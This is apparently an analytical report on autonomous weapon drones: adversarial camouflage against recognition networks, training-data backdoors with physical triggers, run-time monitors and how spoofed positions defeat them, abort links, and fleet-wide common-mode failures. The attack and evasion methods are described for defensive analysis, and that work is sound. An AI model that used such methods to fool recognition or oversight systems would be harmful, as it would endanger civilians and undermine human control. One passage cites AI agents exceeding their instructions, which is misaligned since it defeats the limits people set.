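Even if the drone's position reading is exact, its recognition network may misidentify the target. A network converts the brightness of thousands of pixels into a score for each label. Suppose a very simple network computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adding the results. Random changes of one unit per pixel mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about one. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by 100 by changing each pixel one unit in the right direction. Real networks are more complicated, but they have much the same weakness. Researchers call an input designed to exploit it an adversarial input.

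This is why tests with random noise, or with ordinary dirt and rain, are a poor guide to how a system will perform against an enemy. But the attacker in this example can edit the image, whereas a soldier has to change the object. The soldier's pattern must still work after it is printed, from different distances and angles and in different light.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested whether patterns designed to hide cars from an overhead vehicle detector work as well outdoors as in edited images. The outdoor cameras were at the height of a ten-storey building and on a drone 60 metres up. In the edited images, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86% on average, compared with 73% for a sheet on the roof. Outdoors the roof sheet did better. In a side street it cut confidence by 66%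 to 80%, while the strips cut it by 57% in one test and 25% in another. In a car park, the roof sheet cut confidence by between 25% and 79%.

The design of the pattern may matter less than these numbers suggest. In the edited images, the detector's overall accuracy score was 56% for unaltered cars, 20% for cars with a random pattern on the roof, and 6% for cars with the optimised roof sheet. Covering the roof with almost any unfamiliar pattern therefore caused most of the drop. The optimised pattern had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which it cut by 73%, compared with 29% for the random pattern.

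The researchers also had full access to the detector, which was an old design. An enemy could get similar access by extracting the network from a crashed drone, which is another reason to fit anti-tamper hardware. Other studies are further from field conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports "real-world" tests in which researchers put their patterns on 1:24 scale model cars.

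Complete systems can be harder to fool than the networks inside them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial cars' sign-reading systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success was much lower than in earlier academic results. One likely reason is that commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent even a brief detection.

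The searching drone could use memory in the same way, but that would help only against deception that hides a target. Suppose it takes 20 independent looks at each vehicle and remembers any detection. A pattern that hides a tank in 90% of looks would hide it in all 20 only 12% of the time. But if a disguise made the network mistake a bus for a tank in 10% of looks, the drone would make that mistake at least once 88% of the time. If the designers required most looks to agree before an attack, the bus would almost certainly be safe, but the tank would usually escape. Both rules would work less well than calculated because the same pattern appears in every look, so the looks are not independent. Requiring agreement is still the better way to avoid unintended engagements.

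Most of the experiments are about hiding vehicles, which can make the army miss a target but doesn't kill anybody by mistake. Gallego's scenario requires an innocent object that looks like a target, and the side street and car park tests provide little evidence of how easy it would be to create one.

### Stripes, dummies and ordinary camouflage

Soldiers in Ukraine are already trying to deceive drones without knowing anything about the networks inside them. In 2026, Russian crews painted trucks with zebra stripes, and later with black-and-white swirls, as Ukrainian drones attacked their supply routes. A human would see through the disguise immediately, but in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the Texas spoofing team says it may work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the images the network was trained on. He expects each design to be useful only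 briefly, since engineers can retrain the network on striped trucks. The Russians can then change the paint again.

UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) reports that the Russians have also put uniformed mannequins beside roads, some in pickup trucks with mock machine guns. There are no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. Ukrainian officials told RFE/RL that a human always authorises their strikes, so a successful decoy may have fooled a person as well as a machine.

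Painting military trucks to fool recognition software may indirectly endanger civilians. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy points out that an army wouldn't want a network trained on military buses to recognise school buses too. But if striped trucks keep escaping detection, engineers will be tempted to make the network less strict about what counts as a military truck. This could increase the rate of unintended engagements, even if the enemy only wanted to hide its trucks.

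Ordinary camouflage can also cause a network to misidentify a vehicle's type. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 pictures of military vehicles under branches, nets or special covers. The vehicles are generally still visible, and the main difficulty is telling similar types apart. The pictures are mostly close-ups from the ground, so they are quite different from a drone's images. But the problem matters for any rule that lets a weapon attack only certain types of vehicle. A network that can't distinguish one type of howitzer from another may also be unable to distinguish an enemy's howitzer from an ally's.

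### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker who can reach the training data months before launch can also add images that contain a particular object, called the trigger, and give them a false label. A network trained on these images works normally until the trigger appears, then gives the answer the attacker chose. *BadDet+* (2026) describes two main types of this attack on networks that locate objects. The network either mislabels objects that have the trigger or leaves them out of its results.

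This is called a backdoor, and trials are very unlikely to find it. Unless someone happens to bring the trigger to the test range, 30,000 sorties without a mistake provide no evidence of how the drone will respond to it. The bus with an unusual load on its roof, which fooled the drone by accident in an earlier example, could equally well be a trigger that somebody planted.

Physical conditions also make backdoors harder to use. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), triggers that require image editing are less effective in real-world use. *BadDet+* cites a finding that models trained with artificial triggers respond less reliably to physical ones. A trigger may also appear in a different part of the image than it did in training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a network with small triggers always in the same corner of the image. When they tested triggers in positions across the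 whole image, the backdoor worked only about 4% of the time on average.

They then used an ordinary mug as the trigger and varied its size, position and angle during training. Their method was about 37% more effective than earlier ones under the usual attack strategy, and the network remained just as accurate on clean images. A mug is too small to see from a high-flying drone, but a larger everyday object might work. Researchers have also used an object's angle, or a combination of objects, as the trigger, so an inspector at the scene might see nothing unusual.

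The best protection is probably control over training. Many developers outsource training or adapt a network they downloaded, and either practice gives an attacker an opening to plant a backdoor. An army can keep a record of where every image came from and do the final training itself. It can also train a second network on images from different suppliers and let the drone attack only if both networks agree. A backdoor in one network could not then cause an attack by itself. This safeguard fails if both networks were adapted from the same download, since both could contain the same backdoor.

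### What nobody has measured in the field

DARPA has a programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to test how far laboratory attacks carry over to the battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. DARPA therefore describes the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield as "largely unknown" in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*.

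DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team to attack such systems under more realistic conditions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists the test systems as ground vehicles with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team must consider how its attacks affect several sensors at once. It will get different amounts of information about the systems so that DARPA can see how much an attacker's inside knowledge matters. DARPA says the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is particularly interested in how an enemy might combine methods. For example, an intruder could steal the recognition network and use it to design a pattern for a truck.

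These are the right conditions to vary. A printed pattern that fools a colour camera may have no effect on a thermal one, because it doesn't change the heat of the engine. An attack that needs a copy of the network is much less dangerous if enemies rarely get one. Until tests like these produce results, laboratory success rates are better evidence that a weakness exists than of how often it would matter. The stripes and mannequins show that armies take the weakness seriously, but they don't show that the tricks work, since armies sometimes adopt ones that don't.

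### What a run-time monitor can guarantee

A run-time monitor limits what the drone can do when its recognition network is wrong. A complex controller, which may include neural networks, flies the drone and chooses targets. A much simpler backup can do only something safe, such as stop and hover with the bombs locked. A switching rule compares a few measurements with set limits many times a minute and hands control to the backup before the complex controller can break a limit.

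The rule has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose the drone must not cross the edge of its search area. It flies at up to 30 m/s, the monitor checks its position every 0.5 seconds, and the backup can slow it down at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the drone flies straight at the edge for the whole interval between two checks and then needs its full stopping distance:

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 5) = 15 + 90 = 105 metres.

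The monitor must therefore act at least 105 metres before the limit. If the drone is 106 metres away at one check, it can safely continue, because it will have 91 metres left at the next. If the threshold were 100 metres, a drone just outside it at one check could be only 85 metres from the limit at the next, and would overshoot by about five metres.

Engineers need to account for everything that could use up this margin. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the drone needs another six metres. A tailwind that raises its speed over the ground to 40 m/s increases the distance to 180 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An aeroplane can't hover, so its backup would have to turn it. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², the tightest turn at 30 m/s has a radius of 180 metres, and the monitor would have to act 195 metres before the edge. The monitor must also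 check where the bombs would land, as well as where the drone is.

The drone would stop in time whatever the complex controller did, even if that controller had a bug or a backdoor, as long as the monitor, the backup and the measurements were sound.

A monitor can enforce limits on place, time, speed and bomb count because it can compare each with a set number. But it can't check whether an object is a lawful target, because no simple measurement separates a tank from a tractor, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering. If engineers gave the monitor a second recognition network to make that judgment, it would no longer be simple enough to prove correct.

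The guarantee also fails if the measurements are false, even if the monitor follows its rule perfectly. Suppose spoofed signals place the drone 500 metres further inside its area than it really is. When the monitor calculates that the edge is 105 metres ahead, the drone is already 395 metres outside, and it may stop almost 500 metres over the line.

One solution is to give the monitor its own inertial sensors, set from a known position at launch, and no satellite receiver. Nobody could spoof it by radio, but it would have to allow for drift. If its position estimate could be wrong by 600 metres after an hour, the monitor would need a margin of 705 metres on every side. In a search area ten kilometres square, that would put 26% of the area off limits. An army might accept this near a border or a city and use a smaller margin elsewhere.

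Time is much easier to protect than position. Even an ordinary quartz clock drifts by well under a second in an hour, so a monitor can enforce the end of an attack window without an outside signal. An army that expects heavy spoofing could therefore rely more on short missions than on exact boundaries. If a drone flies at 30 m/s and its bombs lock after ten minutes, it can't attack anything more than about 18 kilometres from its launch point, whatever position its software calculates. Wind or a gliding bomb might add to that distance.

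### Separate software for flying and fighting

The US Air Force divides the software of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, in a partly similar way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) explains that flight software handles basic or planned operations such as taking off, keeping to a path and landing. Separate mission software takes broad directions from a human pilot and works out how to follow them. A government-owned standard defines how the two connect. The aircraft makers are responsible for combining them, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

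This lets the Air Force change the mission software without rewriting the flight software, which keeps the aircraft in the air. *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in early 2026 the manufacturer Anduril switched one of its jets mid-flight from another company's mission software to its own. Suppliers can therefore send out frequent updates, as supporters of fast fielding want, and much of the earlier test evidence about the flight software should remain valid.

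But separating the flight software from the mission software doesn't by itself provide a run-time monitor. A monitor needs a backup simple enough to trust, and the mid-flight switch replaced one complex program with another. Flight software that keeps the aircraft from crashing also doesn't necessarily stop it from attacking the wrong target, because the mission software interprets the mission. The Air Force could add a monitor for weapon release between the two programs, and the standard connection might make that easier.

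These design choices will soon affect many aircraft. The Air Force awarded contracts for aircraft and software in June 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*). It wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

The simpler layer can fail too. On 6 April 2026, one of the jets, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off, injuring no one. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the accident to an error in how the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flights after changing the software. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) adds that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design. Keeping the mission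 software separate could not have prevented the crash, because the fault was in the autopilot, which the mission software relied on to fly the aircraft.

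## Does a link to the operator protect the weapon or expose it?

Once a drone is searching for a target, its crew can cancel an attack only by radio. An enemy can jam the radio so that the crew's orders don't arrive, trace its signals to the crew and shell them, or capture a radio with its encryption keys and send orders to the drone. Designers can prevent hijacking by radio if they leave out the receiver, but then the crew can't recall the drone.

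Both armies in Ukraine have strong reasons to do without a radio link. They jam signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching their targets, Hindustan Times reports. A drone without a radio link also doesn't reveal where its operator is. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Another way to avoid a radio link is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. Russia was the first to do this on a large scale. But a cable limits how far a drone can go, and a drone that circled over a search area for an hour would probably tangle or snap its cable.

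### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. It was one of about six that their operators had programmed to fly to a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

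The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and air defence officials detected no radio signals from them. Investigators found small Nvidia computers on board, a type that costs a few hundred dollars. Because the computer was unencrypted, they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for the kinds of object it would attack, such as propane tanks. People had therefore chosen the place and the class of target before launch, and the software was meant to choose the particular tank.

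The evidence that Russia has built such drones is good. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The evidence about the drone that killed the three civilians is a little weaker, because it comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, points out that the article does not show that drone's wreckage.

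The fatal error seems to have been in flying rather than in recognising the target, since the drone hit a building in its way. An abort link would have helped only if the operators had wanted to stop the attack, and they had deliberately aimed at a petrol station in a city. Even an accurate strike on the station's propane tanks would have endangered civilians.

Leaving out the link protected the drones from takeover by radio. The city has had to use physical defences instead, including about 240 miles of netting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. People have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. Investigators could read in the code what the drones were looking for, which presumably helped.

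### Ukraine's tests and the usual practice

Ukraine may have attacked with drones that had no link to an operator. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that ten drones searched for and killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the number of dead at at least two. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said that "you cannot see the video, nothing" and that the drones would kill everything they found in the area.

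The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and the claim comes from a man whose company makes the drones. If no video came back, someone must have established the result another way, perhaps with a second drone. According to Small Wars Journal, attacks like this may leave no operator logs or recordings, making it hard to check whether they were lawful. The commander also had to be sure before launch that no civilian would enter the area while the drones were flying.

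In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently dismissed defence minister, described newer tests of a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had used it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Digital Trends reports that the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and that Fedorov said the tests had killed no civilians.

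Usually, though, a person picks the target and the software completes the attack. prm.ua's *Ukraine Unleashes AI Hunters* describes a Ukrainian interceptor that automates 95% of the work of shooting down an attack drone, but an operator still selects the target and orders the attack. Many newer drones can also stay on their target when an enemy jams them, according to AP (2026).

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested such software from seven companies. Each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. The published criteria did not include calling off an attack after the lock.

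That omission matters less than it would for a weapon that searches for its own target. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and a person has just looked at the target. A drone that searches for an hour without a link can't be recalled for that whole hour, 180 times as long, and nobody has seen what it will hit.

### What the drone does when contact ends

If a drone does have a link, its designers must decide what it does when the link fails. Each of the four main choices is sensible in some circumstances and dangerous in others:

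| Lost-link behaviour | Sensible when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A person has just approved the target and the attack will end within seconds | The drone is still searching, or civilians could enter the area |
| Circle | The break in contact is likely to be short | Jamming lasts longer than the fuel, or enemy gunners are nearby |
| Return | The drone knows its position and has a safe route | An enemy has faked its position, or can follow it to its crew |
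| Disarm | Civilians or friendly troops are below | The drone is defending people against an attack already under way |

An enemy with a jammer can trigger whichever behaviour the designers chose for a lost link, and can do so when it suits them. If the drone continues, an enemy who wants it to cause a massacre can wait until a bus comes into view and then block the abort order. If it returns, the enemy can keep it away from the battle, or combine jamming with false navigation signals to try to lead it to the wrong airfield, as Iran says it did with the American RQ-170. Designers therefore need to consider which behaviour would do the least harm if an enemy triggered it deliberately, as well as which is best when a radio fails by chance.

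The right response to a lost link can change during a flight. A drone that is still searching for a target could lock its bombs as soon as it lost contact, circle for half a minute in case the radio recovered, and then find its way home by camera. But if its operator had already approved a particular tank and the drone was five seconds from release, finishing the attack might be reasonable. Disarming also has to include making the bombs safe, because a drone that runs out of fuel with live bombs on board can still kill whoever finds it.

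### An abort order that an enemy can't forge

The drone must distinguish its crew's orders from an enemy's. Before take-off, the crew load a secret key into the drone and keep a copy at the ground station. For every order, the ground station uses the key to compute a short code, called an authentication tag, from the order's exact text, and sends the two together. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the tags differ. An enemy without the key can only guess the tag, and with a 64-bit tag and 1,000 guesses a second, an hour of guessing has about one chance in five trillion of success.

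The tag doesn't stop a replay, in which an enemy records a genuine order and sends it again. If the crew ordered the drone to resume attacking after a pause, the enemy could replay that order during the next pause. The usual defence is to number the messages and have the drone reject any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. The drone must keep that last number in permanent memory, or old orders will work again after a restart.

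Numbering orders doesn't by itself stop an enemy from delaying one. The enemy might record an order while jamming the drone's receiver, then send it ten minutes later. The drone would accept it, having received nothing newer. An order to bomb whatever is at a crossroads could arrive after the tanks have left and a bus has stopped there. Each order therefore also needs an expiry time, which the drone can check against its own clock.

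Because a false attack order can kill people, while a false abort usually just wastes a flight, it makes sense to require two people to authorise an attack but let any crew member abort one. Designers could also make an abort irreversible until the drone lands, so that no later message, genuine or forged, could restart the attack. The drawback is that an enemy who stole an abort key could send the drones home.

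A compromise between a full link and none is to give the drone a receiver that accepts only an abort command, and no transmitter. The drone wouldn't reveal itself by radio, and the crew would need to transmit only to stop it. The receiver's software would be short enough for engineers to prove correct, and an intruder who got the abort key still couldn't choose a target. But the crew would have no video, so they would learn of a ceasefire or a column of refugees only from other people, and they wouldn't see the drone mistake a tractor for a tank. A jammer could also block the abort command, just as it could block a full link.

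### Permission that runs out

Jamming prevents an abort because the drone carries on with its attack unless it receives a signal to stop. Designers can instead require the crew to keep renewing a time-limited permission to attack. If a jammer blocks the renewals, the drone's bombs lock when the permission expires.

The designers have to choose how long each permission lasts. If it lasts five minutes and the crew renew it every minute, the drone will have between four and five minutes left when jamming begins. In that time it can fly up to nine kilometres at 30 metres per second and drop both its bombs. A one-minute permission would reduce the danger but make accidental lockouts more common. A five-minute permission runs out only when five renewals in a row fail. If each renewal has a 20% chance of getting lost, and the losses are independent, the probability of that is about one in 3,000.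 A one-minute permission with one renewal a minute would run out after a single failure.

Renewing a drone's permission protects people only if someone considers each renewal. A crew under pressure might set their computer to renew automatically, and the drone would keep its permission for as long as the radio worked, even if nobody was watching. An intruder in the ground station could also renew it. A final deadline that the crew sets before launch, and that no message can extend, would limit both problems.

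Expiring permission could also help with accountability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once an enemy jams a drone, only the choices people made before launch remain relevant to liability. If the crew had to renew permission every few minutes, there would be a record of who let the search continue and when. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) count autonomous weapons among AI agents. They argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable, so a responsible official could not authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

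Expiry has a serious military drawback, though, because an enemy who can't take over a single drone can still jam all those within range until their permissions to attack run out. An army that expects heavy jamming will want long permissions, and it can partly offset their risk by choosing search areas where civilians are unlikely to be.

### How much time a supervisor has

Even a perfect link doesn't help if the operator can't react before the drone releases its bomb. Suppose the drone needs 30 seconds to line up an attack after it recognises a vehicle. The video takes one second to reach the operator, who needs eight seconds to notice the alert and ten to judge the picture. The abort order takes another second to reach the drone, which leaves ten seconds to spare. If a second drone recognises a vehicle at the same moment as the first, the operator will still be judging the second picture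 when that drone releases its bomb.

Larger groups make this kind of supervision impossible. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, according to Hindustan Times. No independent source has confirmed that the system works, but if it does, a soldier who spent 20 seconds on each drone would need more than an hour to check them all once.

The last chance to abort may also come earlier than the operator thinks. A bomb dropped from 1,000 metres takes about 14 seconds to fall, and nobody can stop it during that time unless it has its own receiver or can steer away. The operator's screen should therefore count down to release rather than impact.

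Designers can give the operator more time by making the drone wait. A 30-second pause would matter little against a parked vehicle, but one moving at 15 metres per second would travel 450 metres in that time. A gun defending a ship against missiles can't wait at all, so its crew must decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and which directions it covers. When there is enough time, requiring the operator's approval is safer than allowing a veto, because the weapon then won't carry out a wrongful attack just because the operator was distracted, though it may miss a legitimate one.

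### Locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces faced a similar conflict in the early 1960s over American nuclear weapons in Europe. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about the security of these weapons in allied countries. They halted deliveries to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with coded locks called permissive action links, according to the National Security Archive. American officials wanted the locks to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

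The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any single device could improve both safety and readiness. A lock that stops a thief will also stop an authorised crew who haven't received the code. For decades the US Navy left such locks off its submarines' missiles, partly because a code might not reach a submarine at sea and partly because thieves and allies were unlikely to get at the missiles. A lock made more sense on the Army's weapons in Europe, which were easier for a thief to get at and whose crews were easier for Washington to contact.

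*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. It treats the first requirement as a problem of reliability, which concerns what has to work, and the second as a separate problem of safety, which concerns how things fail. Before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In a crash, fire or similar accident, the limit is one in a million per accident.

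Engineers cannot demonstrate a rate of one in a billion by testing, because the 3/n rule would require three billion trials. Instead, they put the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The barrier has two independent switches, called stronglinks, and each opens only for its own complicated pattern of pulses. One pattern indicates that a person intends to use the weapon, and it must be entered by a human and not stored in the weapon. The other typically comes from sensors that recognise the expected flight path. Nearby parts called weaklinks are designed to fail first in a fire or crash, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate. These switches guard against accidents rather than unauthorised use, which is the purpose of permissive action links.

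The searching drone could have a simpler version with two switches on its bomb-release circuit. One would block the circuit until the crew entered a code, and the other until the drone had flown long enough to be clear of its base. Faulty software could not then drop a bomb on the runway. But a drone that attacks without a link needs its crew's permission in advance, so the crew must enter the code before it leaves radio range. Like a permissive action link, the code switch controls whether an attack can begin but can't be used to recall the weapon.

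In one respect, it should be easier to ensure that a drone never attacks without authorization, because it matters less that a drone always attacks when ordered. If an enemy thought that a country's nuclear weapons might not work, it could be tempted to strike first, whereas a drone that fails to attack when ordered usually wastes only one sortie. An army can therefore put a stricter lock on a drone than on a nuclear weapon, unless the drone is protecting people or the enemy can block every drone's attack at once.

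### Mines that have to expire

A weapon without a link can still stop by itself. In 1996, states agreed a protocol on mines under the UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. It requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs flat, must disable nearly all the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 can still function as a mine after 120 days.

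Out of 10,000 mines, at most 1,000 may survive the first month and at most ten may still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the backup has to disable at least 99% of the remaining mines. Neither mechanism needs a radio, so an enemy can't jam or imitate an order to stop.

The protocol's main lesson for autonomous weapons may be that governments can agree on numbers. Testers can check whether a mine design meets the protocol's limit by leaving about 3,000 mines in a field for 120 days. If none still works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 mines of that design would still work after that time in those conditions. Directive 3000.09 sets no figure for an acceptable level of failure. A rule for drones might limit how many can still explode an hour after their mission should have ended. Meduza reports that some of the Russian drones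 at Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so such a rule would be useful.

However, the limits on mines mostly protect people who arrive after the battle. A mine can legally stay live for its first 30 days and explode under anyone who steps on it. A searching drone could do all its damage in its first hour, so its time limit has to expire before the situation on the ground is likely to change. Ten minutes might be enough to attack a column that a scout has just reported, but not to search a province.

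### Who should hold the stop switch

A weapon's commander may not be the only one who can stop it. The company that supplies its software could disable it with a bad update, or cut off access if the software runs on the company's own servers. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, and that no one can materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

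It isn't clear whether the words about knowledge and approval apply to the whole list or only to changes. The first reading would let a supplier hold a switch that works only with the government's consent, while the second would rule out any switch. Nguyen and Horowitz take the first reading and describe the rule as a ban on "kill switches". Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end their contracts with companies that repeatedly go against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

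Nguyen and Horowitz connect the rule with Anthropic's refusal to drop its contractual limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and turning to other suppliers. Unlike a switch, a contractual limit doesn't turn anything off, but a general who depends on a supplier's servers may reasonably fear that the supplier will enforce the limit by cutting off access during a war.

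There is also a good security reason for the ban. If a supplier can disable every drone it has sold, so can an intruder who breaks into the supplier's systems. But the supplier may be the first to discover that an update makes the drones attack tractors, and without a switch it can only warn the army and wait. One solution is for the drone to accept a stop order only if the army has signed it, and an update only if both the army and the supplier have. The supplier can then prepare a stop order within minutes, but someone in the army has to be on duty to sign it.

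The company that carries the messages can have nearly as much power. Ukraine's forces rely heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says they can destroy even the best-defended target with an average of three drones wherever Starlink reaches in Crimea. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off terminals that Russian troops were using without authorisation. Hindustan Times reports that the Russians then relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. The cutoff helped Ukraine, but it shows that one company can take away part of an army's communications.

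NSPM-11 might not prevent this even for American forces, because its ban covers AI systems and a satellite service is not obviously one. If the army holds the authentication keys, the satellite company can't forge an order to attack, but it can still stop delivering messages. If the drones also need their permission to attack renewed regularly, the company can stop their attacks by suspending the service. An army that wants permissions to expire therefore needs a second route for renewals, such as its own radio relays. Otherwise, it will have given its satellite supplier the kind of switch that NSPM-11 is meant to forbid.

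## How far would one fault or one intrusion spread?

On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian crews began losing contact with drones they controlled through Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The network had started disconnecting military terminals that moved too fast. The cutoff speed varied between units, from 72 to 161 km/h, and the problem affected the whole combat zone, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). A soldier quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) says his unit first blamed the weather. By morning its other Starshield terminals had failed too, and it warned other units not to launch, but some already had. One commander's troops lost drones worth more than $1 million, and attacks stopped for three days, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*.

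Militarnyi reports that SpaceX imposed the limit at the White House's request. Elon Musk and the White House both deny responsibility (Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026)), and a Ukrainian drone specialist thought a software glitch was possible. Whatever the cause, one change to one network disabled drones belonging to many units that had made no mistake. The US Navy had a milder version in August 2025, when a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour (Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026)).

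These were common-mode failures, in which many units fail together because they share something. The drones and boats only became unusable, but autonomous weapons that shared a fault in choosing targets could all attack the wrong targets.

### Why the average failure rate hides the danger

Suppose an army flies 1,000 of the searching drones every day, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of attacking a wrong target. If they fail independently, the army should expect 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 failures a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, and the chance of ten or more is negligible.

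Now suppose the drones fail only when they all meet the same trigger, such as a corrupted map, and the trigger has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring on any given day. The expected number of failures is still 0.1 a day, but when the trigger occurs, all 1,000 drones attack wrong targets on the same day.

A reviewer who sees only the average failure rate can't tell these fleets apart, and the second may look safer in use. After 1,000 days, the first fleet will have had about 100 failures, while the second has a 90% chance of having had none. If it has had none, the 3/n rule puts the chance of a fleet-wide failure below 0.3% a day, because the trigger has had only 1,000 chances to occur, one each day. Its owners could mistakenly apply the rule to a million drone-days instead and put the failure rate below three in a million.

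Most real fleets would have both independent and shared faults. If 1% of each drone's risk came from a shared trigger, the whole fleet would have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. That is billions of times more likely than ten drones failing independently on the same day. Fixing half of the independent faults would barely change the risk of the whole fleet failing, and an enemy who knows the shared trigger can choose when to set it off.

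Scharre advises armies to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together. He thinks people are safer in this respect, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. He is mostly right, but many crews can rely on the same out-of-date data. Such data reportedly led US forces to strike a girls' school in Iran.

### What a fleet shares

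| Shared part | Example of a fault or intrusion | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A clock error grows the longer a drone is switched on | All drones left on for too long fail |
| Recognition network | A certain roof load makes a bus look like an armoured vehicle | Any drone that sees such a bus may attack it |
| Keys | An enemy extracts a shared key from a crashed drone | The enemy can send orders to every drone in radio range |
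| Update server | An intruder gets a false update accepted | Every drone that installs it is compromised |
| Map data | A border is in the wrong place | Drones near that border search the wrong country |

Drones that share a fault may not all fail at once. If only one drone in 100 meets a bus with the wrong load, a fleet of 1,000 will make about ten mistaken attacks, and the army may notice the fault after the first. Faults that depend on the date, or that appear as soon as a drone installs an update, are worse because no drone fails before the others, so the army gets no warning.

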